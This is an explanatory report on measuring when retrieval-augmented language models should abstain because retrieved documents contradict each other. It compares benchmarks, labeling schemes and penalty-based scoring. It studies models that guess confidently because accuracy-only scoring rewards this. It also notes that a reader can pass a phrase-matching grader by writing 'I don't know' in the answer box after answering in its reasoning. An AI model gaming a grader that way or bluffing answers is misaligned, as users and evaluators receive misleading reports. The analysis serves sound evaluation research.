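# Measuring calibrated abstention when retrieved documents contradict each other

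## Background: readers, contradictory documents and the option to abstain

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search step fetches, as well as what it learned in training. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes that work this way, as Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues noted in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025). The documents sometimes disagree, and the model can then pick one of the competing answers or abstain by saying that the evidence does not settle the question. Calibrated abstention means declining to answer when an answer would probably be wrong, and answering otherwise.

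### From question to response

The process has four steps:

1. A user asks a question.
2. A *retriever*, usually a search engine or a similar ranking program, picks the documents in a collection that best match the question.
3. The system puts a handful of these documents, or extracts from them, into the input of a language model together with the question. This model is the *reader*.
4. The reader writes the response.

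A retriever can search the whole web or a single encyclopedia, and it can return many documents. The readers that Chen, Zhang and Choi studied in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) read up to a hundred short Wikipedia passages, while Cattan and colleagues used the top ten Google results. This kind of retriever ranks documents by how well they match the question, without checking whether they agree with each other, so the reader has to handle any disagreement.

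Suppose someone asks when season 5 of the TV series *Prison Break* came out, and a search returns three documents that give May 30, 2017 and two that give April 4, 2017. The split is invented, but Cattan and colleagues found both dates in real search results. The season premiered on April 4 and ended on May 30. A reader that goes with the majority will reply "May 30, 2017", which is wrong, and the user won't learn that two documents had the right date. If the split had gone the other way, the reader would have given the right date in equally confident wording, so the user can't tell from the reply whether the date is correct.

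Counting documents is also less informative than it looks, because web pages copy each other and several that agree may share one source. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 logged answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. A third of the answers cited several web addresses whose support came from a single source.

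### Contradiction, missing evidence and memory

A *contradiction*, or conflict, exists when two or more retrieved documents support different answers to the same question. Two other problems resemble it. Evidence can be missing, so that no retrieved document contains an answer at all. Or the documents can clash with the reader's *parametric memory*, which is what the reader knows from training, apart from the retrieved documents. (The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

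In an example from *ConflictRAG* (2026), a search for the recommended intake of vitamin D returns a 2010 guideline of 400 IU and a 2020 guideline of 600–800 IU, so the documents contradict each other. If the search returned only the 2010 guideline and the reader's parametric memory held the newer figure, the conflict would be between the document and that memory. If the search returned only pages about where vitamin D comes from, the evidence would be missing.

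Readers can handle one of these problems well and another badly. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small language models five passages per question and told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient. When none of the passages contained an answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. Setiawan then altered one passage to support a wrong answer, for instance by changing the name of a singer, while the other four still contained no answer. The models then answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the questions, depending on the model and question set. This second condition contains no contradiction in the sense used above, since only one passage gives any answer, and only the model's own memory could reveal the error. A reader that fails in this condition might still detect a contradiction between two passages that give different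 dates.

These problems also interact. Chen and colleagues took questions that their reader had answered correctly and replaced the answer in every retrieved passage with a wrong one. On one standard question set, a reader trained with a hundred passages gave the original answer only 2.4% of the time, relying instead on the passages. When they altered only some of the passages, so that the documents disagreed, readers tended to favor the answer that matched their parametric memory. These 2022 models were much weaker than current ones, but the same complication applies to testing any reader. A correct answer to a contradictory set of documents does not show that the reader weighed them, because the answer may have come from memory.

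According to *ConflictScore* (2026), most earlier research on knowledge conflicts focused more on conflicts between documents and a model's memory than on conflicts among the documents. Artificial tests overstate how often conflicts with memory occur. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), 97% of the supporting evidence in one synthetic dataset contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B had predicted without evidence, compared with 58% in a dataset of real retrieved evidence.

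### Four possible responses

Faced with the two *Prison Break* dates, a reader has four options:

- *One answer.* The reader states a single date and does not mention the other.
- *Abstention*, or refusal. The reader gives no answer because the evidence does not settle the question.
- *A hedge.* The reader gives an answer with a stated degree of doubt, such as "probably April 4, 2017, but I am not certain".
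- *A several-sided answer.* The reader sets out the competing answers and, ideally, which documents support each: two pages give April 4, three give May 30.

Which of these is best depends on why the documents disagree. An outdated page calls for different treatment from a dispute among experts.

Researchers do not all define abstention in the same way. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty and offering several perspectives without preferring one. (Its definition also covers refusals of harmful requests, which are a separate subject.) *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a language model to grade responses and instructs it to count expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. The same hedge can therefore count as an answer in one test and as an abstention in another.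 Two published abstention rates are comparable only if both tests classify hedges and several-sided answers in the same way.

### Selective prediction, confidence and calibration

The idea of letting a model decline to answer is older than language models that search the web. *Selective prediction* combines a predictor with a rule for whether to release each prediction. The share of questions the system answers is its *coverage*.

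The rule usually relies on a *confidence score*, a number meant to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct or to estimate that likelihood. Chen and colleagues used the probability that the reader assigned to the words of its own answer, and also trained a separate small model to predict whether the answer would match the reference. Setiawan had the models write a number from 0 to 100. The system answers when the score is above some threshold and abstains when it is below. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. If higher-scored answers are more often correct, it also lowers the share of errors among the questions the system still answers.

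A confidence score can rank answers well, so that wrong answers mostly get the lowest scores. It can also be *calibrated*, meaning that stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. If a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them. A score can have either property without the other. For example, where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't separate rainy days from dry ones.

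In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested both properties in eleven models that read a set of search results and assign probabilities to the possible reasons for any disagreement. Two of the models, Jev 1.13 and Decider Flash v1.2, each picked the right reason for 61.8% of queries, but Jev's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, and Decider Flash's by about 3. To test the ranking, the researchers gave a larger language model the quarter of queries on which each model was least confident. For eight of the eleven, the combination did about as well as the larger model alone, at 25–37% of its cost.

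If a reader abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence scores only need to rank answers well, because the tester or operator can adjust the threshold until the error rate is acceptable. Calibration matters when someone interprets the score itself, for example when a user sees an answer hedged as 80% certain.

### Why accuracy cannot measure this

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a reader answers correctly. Wrong answers and abstentions both count as zero, so accuracy is useless for judging when a reader should abstain.

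Suppose two readers are given the same 100 questions. On 75 of them the documents agree, and both readers answer correctly. On the other 25 the documents contradict each other. One reader guesses every time and is right on 10, while the other abstains on all 25. The guesser has an accuracy of 85% but gives users 15 wrong answers, while the abstaining reader has an accuracy of 75% and gives them none. The guesser would have the higher accuracy even if only one of its guesses had been right.

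Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. When only accuracy is scored, a guess can gain a point but never lose one, so abstaining is never the better choice, however uncertain the model is. They point to SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Developers choose between models partly on such scores, so the incentive to guess also affects their products. SimpleQA supplies no documents, but the same incentive applies when a reader has them.

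The usual ways of marking an answer correct cause further problems. Exact match requires the response to be identical to a reference answer, so a several-sided answer that gives the right date, the wrong date and the documents behind each will fail. An answer can also be marked correct even though the reader did not acknowledge a contradiction. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, all 256 Yuanbao answers had passed an automatic check for correctness, but 32 of them did not acknowledge that the retrieved sources disagreed.

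### How often search results contradict each other

The standard estimate is about 25% of questions. It comes from Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, who built a dataset called QACC. They took questions that an earlier dataset, AmbigQA, labels as unambiguous, and retrieved up to ten Google results for each. Crowd workers then judged whether the results, read one at a time, gave more than one possible answer. Over the 1,510 questions about a quarter did, though the share ranged from 19% to 29% across the three portions of the dataset. (Setiawan restates the figure as a quarter of retrieved contexts; Liu and colleagues counted questions.)

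Questions with a contradiction had 2.47 distinct answers on average. At least half of the documents supported a single answer in only 29% of these questions, so a reader will usually face less agreement than the three-to-two majority in the *Prison Break* example. GPT-4o-mini also did worse on questions with a contradiction, matching the reference exactly on 43% of them, compared with 54% of those without one. Some of that gap may arise because disputed questions are harder.

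The 25% figure may be too high or too low. Liu and colleagues counted any difference between the answers as a contradiction, and each question had one annotator. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, agreement on whether a contradiction existed was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also worked from the short snippets that Google displays, and Cattan and colleagues found that snippets can seem to contradict each other when the full pages do not. For a question about when Toyota "first came", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the pages were describing different events in the company's history. The figure may be too low because QACC leaves out subjective and ambiguous questions, which people often ask and on which sources presumably disagree more.

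How often documents contradict each other depends heavily on the collection. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) checked answers from AmbigQA, the dataset behind QACC, against the rest of Wikipedia. They found that 4.0% of the answers contradicted something there, compared with 3.3% of Wikipedia facts in general. Both figures are lower bounds, because the search tool can miss contradictions. Over half of the contradictions they collected were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date.

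Zhao and colleagues' audit of a deployed product allows a newer estimate of how often sources disagree. They checked each answer in stages and stopped at the first failure, so only 144 of the 256 answers reached the check for disagreeing sources. Their counts imply that 54 of those 144 answers, or 37.5%, had such sources. Even if none of the other 112 did, the rate would be 21%. This estimate cannot replace the QACC figure, because it covers one service and only answers that had already passed as correct, but it gives no reason to think the problem has disappeared.

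At rates like these, most questions in a natural sample would come with documents that agree, so a test built from such a sample would have to be large to include many contradictions. Test makers therefore tend to pick questions that are likely to bring up conflicting documents. Cattan and colleagues did so for their benchmark, in which 65% of the 458 queries have conflicting results. They warn that this share reflects their selection and may not match what search engines return.

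## What counts as the right response to each kind of contradiction

An abstention score compares what a reader did with a label for what it should have done. When no retrieved document contains an answer, the reader should clearly abstain. When the documents contradict each other, someone has to decide which response is right, and researchers have decided differently, in one case for the same questions and documents.

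### The five categories of CONFLICTS

CONFLICTS, which Cattan and colleagues released in June 2025, was the first benchmark to record why the sources for each question disagree. It sorts these disagreements into five categories and gives each an expected behavior, the researchers' approximation of how a person would typically respond.

| Category | Questions | Example | Expected behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
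| No conflict | 161 | When did the *Titanic* set sail? One page gives April 10, 1912, another just April 1912. | One clear answer, with no alternatives and no expressed doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | What does CI mean in the police? Confidential informant, or circle inspector. | All the valid answers combined, without framing them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? Some pages report benefits, others advise against it. | A neutral summary that makes the disagreement explicit |
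| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38. | The most recent answer; mentioning older ones is optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page wrongly gives May 30, 2017. | The correct answer from reliable sources, ignoring the false one |

Complementary information and conflicting opinions are the hardest categories to tell apart. Annotators had to ask whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. By that test, "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" belongs under complementary information even though pages differ on whether the bus or the car is faster, because the answer depends on the city. "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" belongs under conflicting opinions because one person couldn't reasonably agree with both answers.

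Cattan and colleagues report conflicting results for 65% of their questions because they count complementary information as a conflict. Counting only incompatible answers lowers the share to 40% (182 of 458).

None of the five expected behaviors is abstention. Annotators could also mark a question as having no relevant sources, but Cattan and colleagues removed the 18 questions that received this label, so the dataset lacks the cases where declining would most clearly have been right. They also decided against having the reader ask which meaning of an ambiguous question the user intended, because they wanted one approach that would work for every category.

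### How the labels were made

The 458 questions come from earlier datasets. The largest groups are 162 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics from ConflictingQA and 146 SituatedQA questions, whose answers depend on place or time. Each question has 9.2 search results on average. From each page, the researchers kept the 512-token passage (a few hundred words) that best matched the question.

Two annotators with linguistic expertise labeled each question independently and then resolved their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result. To save the annotators from reading every page in full, the researchers showed them a short answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had generated from each search result and told them to treat it as an optional hint. For questions in the three categories with a single correct answer, the annotators also wrote down that answer.

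Other annotators have applied the same categories fairly consistently. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used them for its own benchmark, and reviewers agreed on the category for 95% of the candidate questions. On the paper's separate training data, agreement was 83%.

CONFLICTS has only five misinformation questions, so its scores barely measure how a reader treats a false source. Cattan and colleagues think false pages are rare among the top results because search engines demote them.

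### How readers scored

Cattan and colleagues scored each response in three ways:

- *Factual grounding* is the share of factual sentences that the search results support.
- *Answer recall* is the share of responses that contain the correct answer, measured on the 228 questions that have one.
- *Expected behavior* is the share of responses that handle the disagreement in the way the category requires. A language model made this judgment, using a separate prompt for each category with two or three good and bad examples. It agreed with human judges on 89 of 100 responses.

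The same response can pass some measures and fail others. One reader model wrote that season 5 of *Prison Break* premiered on April 4, 2017, and then that it was released on May 30, 2017. Each sentence has a source and the response includes the correct date, but it fails on expected behavior because it treats a true source and a false one as compatible.

The researchers first tested six models with an ordinary prompt that asked for a concise, cited answer and did not mention disagreement. The share of responses that showed the expected behavior ranged from 59.4% for Gemma 3 27B to 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning. Answer recall was between 87% and 92%, so the models usually found the right answer when there was one but had trouble presenting the disagreement.

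Asking the models to reason about the type of conflict helped somewhat. When a model first predicted the type and then wrote its response with that prediction in view, the rate of expected behavior rose by 9 points on average. Doing both in a single step added 5.5 points. Giving the model the correct type added 24 points, and every model then produced the right kind of response between 87% and 91% of the time.

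Performance was weakest on contested questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning handled 36.2% of them as expected under the ordinary prompt and 73.3% when it predicted the category first. On questions without a conflict, the same change lowered its score from 78.4% to 74.7%, perhaps because a model looking for disagreement sometimes reports it where there is none. The researchers read 40 of this model's failures and found that it gave only one viewpoint or heavily favored one on contested questions, and often hedged unnecessarily on questions with a settled or updated answer.

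Newer models are a little better at predicting why the documents disagree, which determines the right response. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 on 406 of the questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted the category correctly on 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The same questions, relabeled for abstention

In June 2026 a second group used CONFLICTS with different labels. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained models to judge which of two chains of reasoning is more trustworthy. The training used mathematics problems, and they wanted to know whether it also made models more careful with conflicting sources. They regrouped the five categories as follows:

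- *Answerable, normal* (166 questions): no conflict and misinformation. They put the five misinformation questions here because they considered the false information easy to identify and ignore.
- *Answerable, outdated* (62 questions): outdated information, where the reader should give the newest answer.
- *Abstain* (230 questions): complementary information and conflicting opinions, on the grounds that no single agreed answer exists.

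The two schemes agree that 228 questions have one right answer. For the other 230, just over half of the dataset, Cattan and colleagues expect the reader to set out several answers, while Li and colleagues expect it to give none.

Li and colleagues included this rule in their prompt, which tells the reader to check whether there is a single answer that essentially everyone would agree on, and to abstain if there is not. The prompt also includes the instruction "When in doubt, prefer abstaining." The reader writes out its reasoning, then puts a short final answer in a marked box.

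A program then searches only the text in the last box for phrases that signal abstention, such as "I don't know", "unknown", "no consensus", "insufficient information" and "cannot answer". An empty box does not count as an abstention. On the 230 *abstain* questions, a match is correct and anything else is wrong. On the 228 answerable questions, a match is wrong, and the program compares any other answer with the reference, first by word overlap and then, if necessary, with a language model as judge.

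The best small model Li and colleagues tested, with 4 billion parameters, scored 55.1% overall. It abstained correctly in 35.1% of its attempts on the *abstain* questions, compared with 42.1% for the same model before this training. They point out that the untrained model also abstained often on answerable questions, where it scored worse. A reader that writes "I don't know" every time would score 50.2% overall under these labels, only 4.9 points below the trained model. Under the original labels, that reader should score zero on expected behavior.

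### One question under both schemes

"Who has the biggest airport?" is a complementary question in CONFLICTS, because the answer depends on what "biggest" means. Cattan and colleagues' example of a failing response names only King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia, the largest by land area. Their example of a passing response explains that size can mean several things, then names King Fahd for area and Hartsfield-Jackson Atlanta for passenger traffic.

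The table gives the verdicts on these two responses and a plain abstention. Its last column applies a third rule, which Li and colleagues used elsewhere in the same paper to detect abstention on *AbstentionBench*. Cattan and colleagues published two of the verdicts, and the rest follow from applying each rule as written.

| Final response | CONFLICTS, original labels | CONFLICTS, relabeled | Judge for AbstentionBench |
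|---|---|---|---|
| King Fahd only | Fails | Fails | Not an abstention |
| King Fahd by area, Atlanta by passengers | Passes | Fails | Abstention |
| "I don't know" | Fails | Passes | Abstention |

The two-airport response passes under the original labels but fails under the new ones because its box contains no abstention phrase. For AbstentionBench, however, Li and colleagues used a judge instructed to count a response as an abstention if it answers each reading of an ambiguous question. The same response can therefore be a wrong answer in one test and a correct abstention in another within the same paper. This matters for comparisons because AbstentionBench and CONFLICTS both draw on the part of SituatedQA about places, which supplied 105 of the CONFLICTS questions.

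When a program grades by matching phrases in the answer box, the score also depends on wording. If the question is where the hot dog originated, a reader that writes "Frankfurt or Vienna" in the box fails and one that writes "no consensus" passes, even if both described the dispute the same way in their reasoning. A reader can also describe both airports in full in its reasoning, write "I don't know" in the box and pass. If users see the reasoning, they get an answer that covers both airports, but the program records an abstention.

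### Whether to abstain or present both sides

The argument for abstaining starts from a user who needs one answer and will act on it. In AbstentionBench's opening example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Any definite dose would be a guess, and a list of doses for different breeds would invite the owner to guess instead. Software that passes the reader model's output to another program also needs one answer, since a date field can't hold two dates and an explanation.

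Another reason to abstain is that the evidence may give no grounds for choosing. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on contradictory information with a "Can't be answered" option, which it treated as the right response because the models had too little information to resolve the conflict. Most models still chose an answer in most cases. Naming the sources of the competing claims barely changed how often most models abstained. The answers followed a consistent ranking of source types, and for 11 of the 13 models this ranking was the same as when they couldn't abstain. A user who sees only the chosen answer would not know that it was decided by the model's preference for a kind of source. This supports abstaining over picking one side, but the models had no option to report both claims, so the experiment can't show that abstaining is better than reporting both.

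Mishra and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a system that refuses whenever sources disagree is no better than one that gives a confident wrong answer, since a suitably worded answer is often compatible with the disagreement. Their benchmark keeps the expected behavior from CONFLICTS for each type of conflict and expects refusal only when the evidence is insufficient. Of its 736 questions, 608 are answerable and 128 should be refused.

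Abstaining also lowers user satisfaction. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate correct answers, false answers and refusals from an AI system over 18 exchanges. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason for the refusal, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent. People also did not consider answers from a system that sometimes refused more accurate than answers from one that never did.

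These findings show that users dislike refusals, not that refusals serve them badly. If satisfaction were the standard, a false answer would score higher than an honest refusal. The study excluded polarizing topics and did not test answers that present several sides, so it doesn't show how people would react to a summary of a real dispute.

The case for presenting all the answers is strong for complementary questions. If the retrieved documents explain both meanings of CI, "I don't know" withholds correct information that the user could easily sort out. The case is less clear for contested questions. A summary of the evidence on fasting and diabetes gives a patient something to discuss with a doctor, but it also leaves the patient to weigh that evidence, which they may not be able to do. The quality of the summary also depends on how well the model selects which views to include.

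Abstention is most justified when a factual question has one right answer, the documents disagree, and nothing in them shows which is correct. Neither scheme isolates this case. CONFLICTS mostly treats factual disagreements as outdated information or misinformation, and in both categories the annotators supplied a correct answer. In the *Prison Break* example, the documents support the correct answer because one page explains that May 30 was the date of the finale. If the reader had received only the two dates, the correct answer would still be April 4, but the documents would not justify choosing it. The reader could then report both dates or abstain, and scoring only April 4 as correct would reward a lucky guess.

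### What a benchmark has to declare

Benchmark makers therefore need to state which responses pass for each kind of contradiction, and whether their labels reflect the truth or only what the documents allow a reader to conclude. They also need to publish the number of questions of each kind, since the mix determines what a reader can score by abstaining every time. Separate scores for each kind are more informative than a single total. Mishra and colleagues report four scores separately for a similar reason. Each score covers a different subset of their questions, so the four are not directly comparable.

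The rule for detecting an abstention should specify how to classify hedges and several-sided answers, and whether it applies to the whole response or only to a final box. The prompt matters as much as this rule. Cattan and colleagues' ordinary prompt tests what readers do when sources disagree and they have no instructions for handling it. Li and colleagues' prompt tests whether readers can follow a stated rule for abstaining, so a low score means they failed either to recognize when the rule applies or to follow it.

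The choice of judge can also change a score substantially. When Khatri and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the original answer prompt from CONFLICTS, 87.9% of its responses showed the expected behavior, compared with the 65.7% that Cattan and colleagues had published for that model. Khatri and colleagues note that their judge was more lenient, though the hosted model may also have changed. Their judge agreed with human labels on 92% of 100 responses, but about 90% of the responses passed, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed nearly as often.

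The benefit of predicting the category first depended on which model judged the responses. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, the rate of expected behavior rose from 87.9% to 91.6%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash judging the same responses, it fell from 91.1% to 89.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Only supplying the correct category improved the rate under both judges.

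## Scoring a single decision to answer or abstain

Once a grader has sorted the responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the tester has to decide how many points each is worth. The simplest way to remove the incentive to guess that accuracy creates is to deduct points for wrong answers.

### The penalty rule

The *penalty rule* gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ (lambda) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The tester chooses the penalty λ, and when λ is 0, the rule is the same as accuracy.

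Suppose the reader's best answer has probability p of being right. Whether to give it follows in three steps:

1. The answer earns 1 point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is p − λ(1 − p).
2. Abstaining always earns 0, so answering pays only when p − λ(1 − p) is greater than 0.
3. Rearranged, this means that p must exceed λ/(1 + λ).

The five *Prison Break* documents split three to two over the date. If the majority is right in 60% of such splits, p = 0.6. At λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. At λ = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and answering earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average. The reader should answer at λ = 1 and abstain at λ = 3, although the evidence is the same. These scores are averages over many such questions. On this one the majority is wrong, so giving the majority's date loses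 λ points.

The 0.6 is only an assumption, since the share of documents supporting an answer is not the probability that it is right. If a reader assigns its answers a 0.9 chance of being right when the true chance is 0.6, then at λ = 3 the expected score appears to be 0.6 points per answer but is actually −0.6. A fixed λ also fixes the threshold, so nobody can raise it afterwards to correct for inflated confidence. Under this rule, confidence scores therefore have to be calibrated, at least near the threshold, and not just rank answers well.

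The threshold is known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on programs that may decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states that the classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, and abstain if that loss exceeds the loss from abstaining. This is equivalent to the penalty rule if an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 1/(1 + λ). With a penalty of λ = 3, an abstention is treated as a quarter as bad as an error.

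Franc and colleagues also proved that answering only when the risk of error is below some cutoff is the best policy for two other goals. One is to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate below a limit. The other is to make as few errors as possible while answering a minimum share of questions. Only the value of the cutoff changes from one goal to another.

### Stating the penalty in the question

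Testers who penalized errors usually did not tell the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed adding the scoring to each question. The added text tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is the *confidence target*, and gives the points for each outcome. The penalty that makes t the break-even point is t/(1 − t), which is Chow's threshold solved for λ. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 gives 3, and a target of 0.9 gives 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which is a slip: a penalty of 2 belongs to a target of 0.67.)

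Some human exams, including India's JEE and the American AMC mathematics contests, already announce how they mark wrong answers. If the penalty is secret, a reader that is 60% sure has no basis for deciding whether to answer, and the ranking of readers depends on a number that only the tester knows. Stating the penalty makes it possible for a single reader to be the best at every target.

Kalai and colleagues use the term *behavioral calibration* for a reader that, at any stated target, answers when its chance of being right exceeds the target and abstains otherwise. The reader doesn't have to state a probability. A tester can check for behavioral calibration by asking the same questions at several targets. At a target of 0.9, at least 90% of the answers should be right. The answers that the reader gives at 0.75 but withholds at 0.9 should be right between 75% and 90% of the time. The second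 check is stricter, because a reader can pass the first by answering only a few very easy questions.

They also wanted stated targets in the benchmarks that developers already use, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if every major benchmark rewards guessing. In June 2025, they examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that fails to help scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6, so an honest abstention may score lower than a hallucination. None of the ten tests how a reader handles contradictory documents.

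In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They worded the penalty as a reward for abstaining, such as 75% credit, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3. Stating the rule helped every model when the penalty was 1. Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. The models also abstained more as the stated reward rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering.

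The researchers then added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the models weren't told how they would be scored, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four, including a drop from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject it. But it improved the score at every penalty when the scoring was stated, including at a penalty of 0, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

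Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Although o4-mini is slightly more accurate, GPT-5-mini scores higher at any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer.

### Benchmarks that charge for errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is such a benchmark, built by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions covering 42 topics, without documents or search. Its index is the penalty rule with λ = 1, multiplied by 100, and partly correct answers count as 0, like abstentions. Only three models scored above 0, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. GPT-5 had higher accuracy than Claude 4.1 Opus (39% against 36%), but when it did not answer correctly, it gave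 a wrong answer 81% of the time, rather than abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. The prompt told the models that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong, but not how much better.

Artificial Analysis released a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon leads its leaderboard with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but ranks third with a score of 46. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and that Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% incorrectly. The two would tie if the penalty per wrong answer were roughly 0.5.

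Jackson and colleagues suggested halving the penalty for wrong answers in a future version. They considered the existing penalty harsh because a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36. This change would reduce the advantage of always abstaining, but it would also lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third, so a guess with a 40% chance of being right would score better on average than abstaining.

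The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, does not use the penalty score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and another 5% is one minus the *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore depends on the model's other results. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 questions, wrong on 12 and abstains on 28. It gains from answering one more question only if it is at least 67% likely to be right. For a model that is right on 20, wrong on 24 and abstains on 56, which has the same hallucination rate, the break-even point is about 44%. The stronger model thus has to be more confident before it answers, which is hard to justify by the harm an error does to a user.

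In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also added an option to decline to its multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks in the 2025 survey. It words the option in ten different ways, presumably so that a model's score depends less on any one phrasing. The headline score of the index that includes this test also depends on the model's confidence. Right answers score above 50 out of 100 and wrong ones below 50, and confidence moves the score within each half.

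### Objections

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely give a confidence threshold, so a test that states its penalties is less like ordinary use than one that doesn't mention scoring. Stating the scoring can change behavior greatly. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. When told that only correct answers earned credit, it abstained on 1.5% and was wrong on 76.7%. A score under stated penalties therefore shows whether a reader can adapt to the stakes it is given, but not how cautious it will be when a user asks a question without stating any.

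The rule also has only three outcomes, and contradictory documents often call for a fourth, in which the reader describes the disagreement. The instructions for the AA-Omniscience grader include a question about who first proposed a well-known philosophical thought experiment. The sample response says that the model does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues classify this response as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. By the same logic, a reader that says it cannot tell which date is right, and then gives both with their sources, would earn the same 0 as one that writes only "I don't know". The penalty rule can measure whether a reader was right to commit to one answer, but a useful account of the disagreement needs a separate score.

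A single λ also penalizes all errors equally, so a premiere date that is off by a day gets the same penalty as one that is off by a decade.

### Counting refusals

Many tests label each question as one the reader should answer or one that calls for abstention, then count how often the reader makes the right choice. Suppose a test has 70 questions to answer and 30 that call for abstention. In those 30, the documents contradict each other and nothing in them shows which is right, so any single answer counts as wrong.

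| Outcome | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer: right answer | 60 | 42 |
| Question to answer: wrong answer | 7 | 3 |
| Question to answer: abstention | 3 | 25 |
| Question calling for abstention: answer | 15 | 5 |
| Question calling for abstention: abstention | 15 | 25 |

The usual measures all come from these counts:

| Measure | Definition | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
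| False refusal rate | Share of the 70 on which the reader abstains | 4.3% | 35.7% |
| Missed refusal rate | Share of the 30 that the reader answers | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Precision of refusal | Share of the reader's abstentions that fall on the 30 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Recall of refusal | Share of the 30 on which the reader abstains | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| F1 of refusal | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 62.5% | 62.5% |
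| Mean accuracy | Average of the share of the 70 answered correctly and recall | 67.9% | 71.7% |
| Penalty score, λ = 1 | (right − wrong) / 100 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Penalty score, λ = 3 | (right − 3 × wrong) / 100 | −0.06 | 0.18 |

F1 does not distinguish the two readers, even though one abstains on 18 questions and the other on 50. Reader B has the higher mean accuracy, and which reader has the better penalty score depends on λ.

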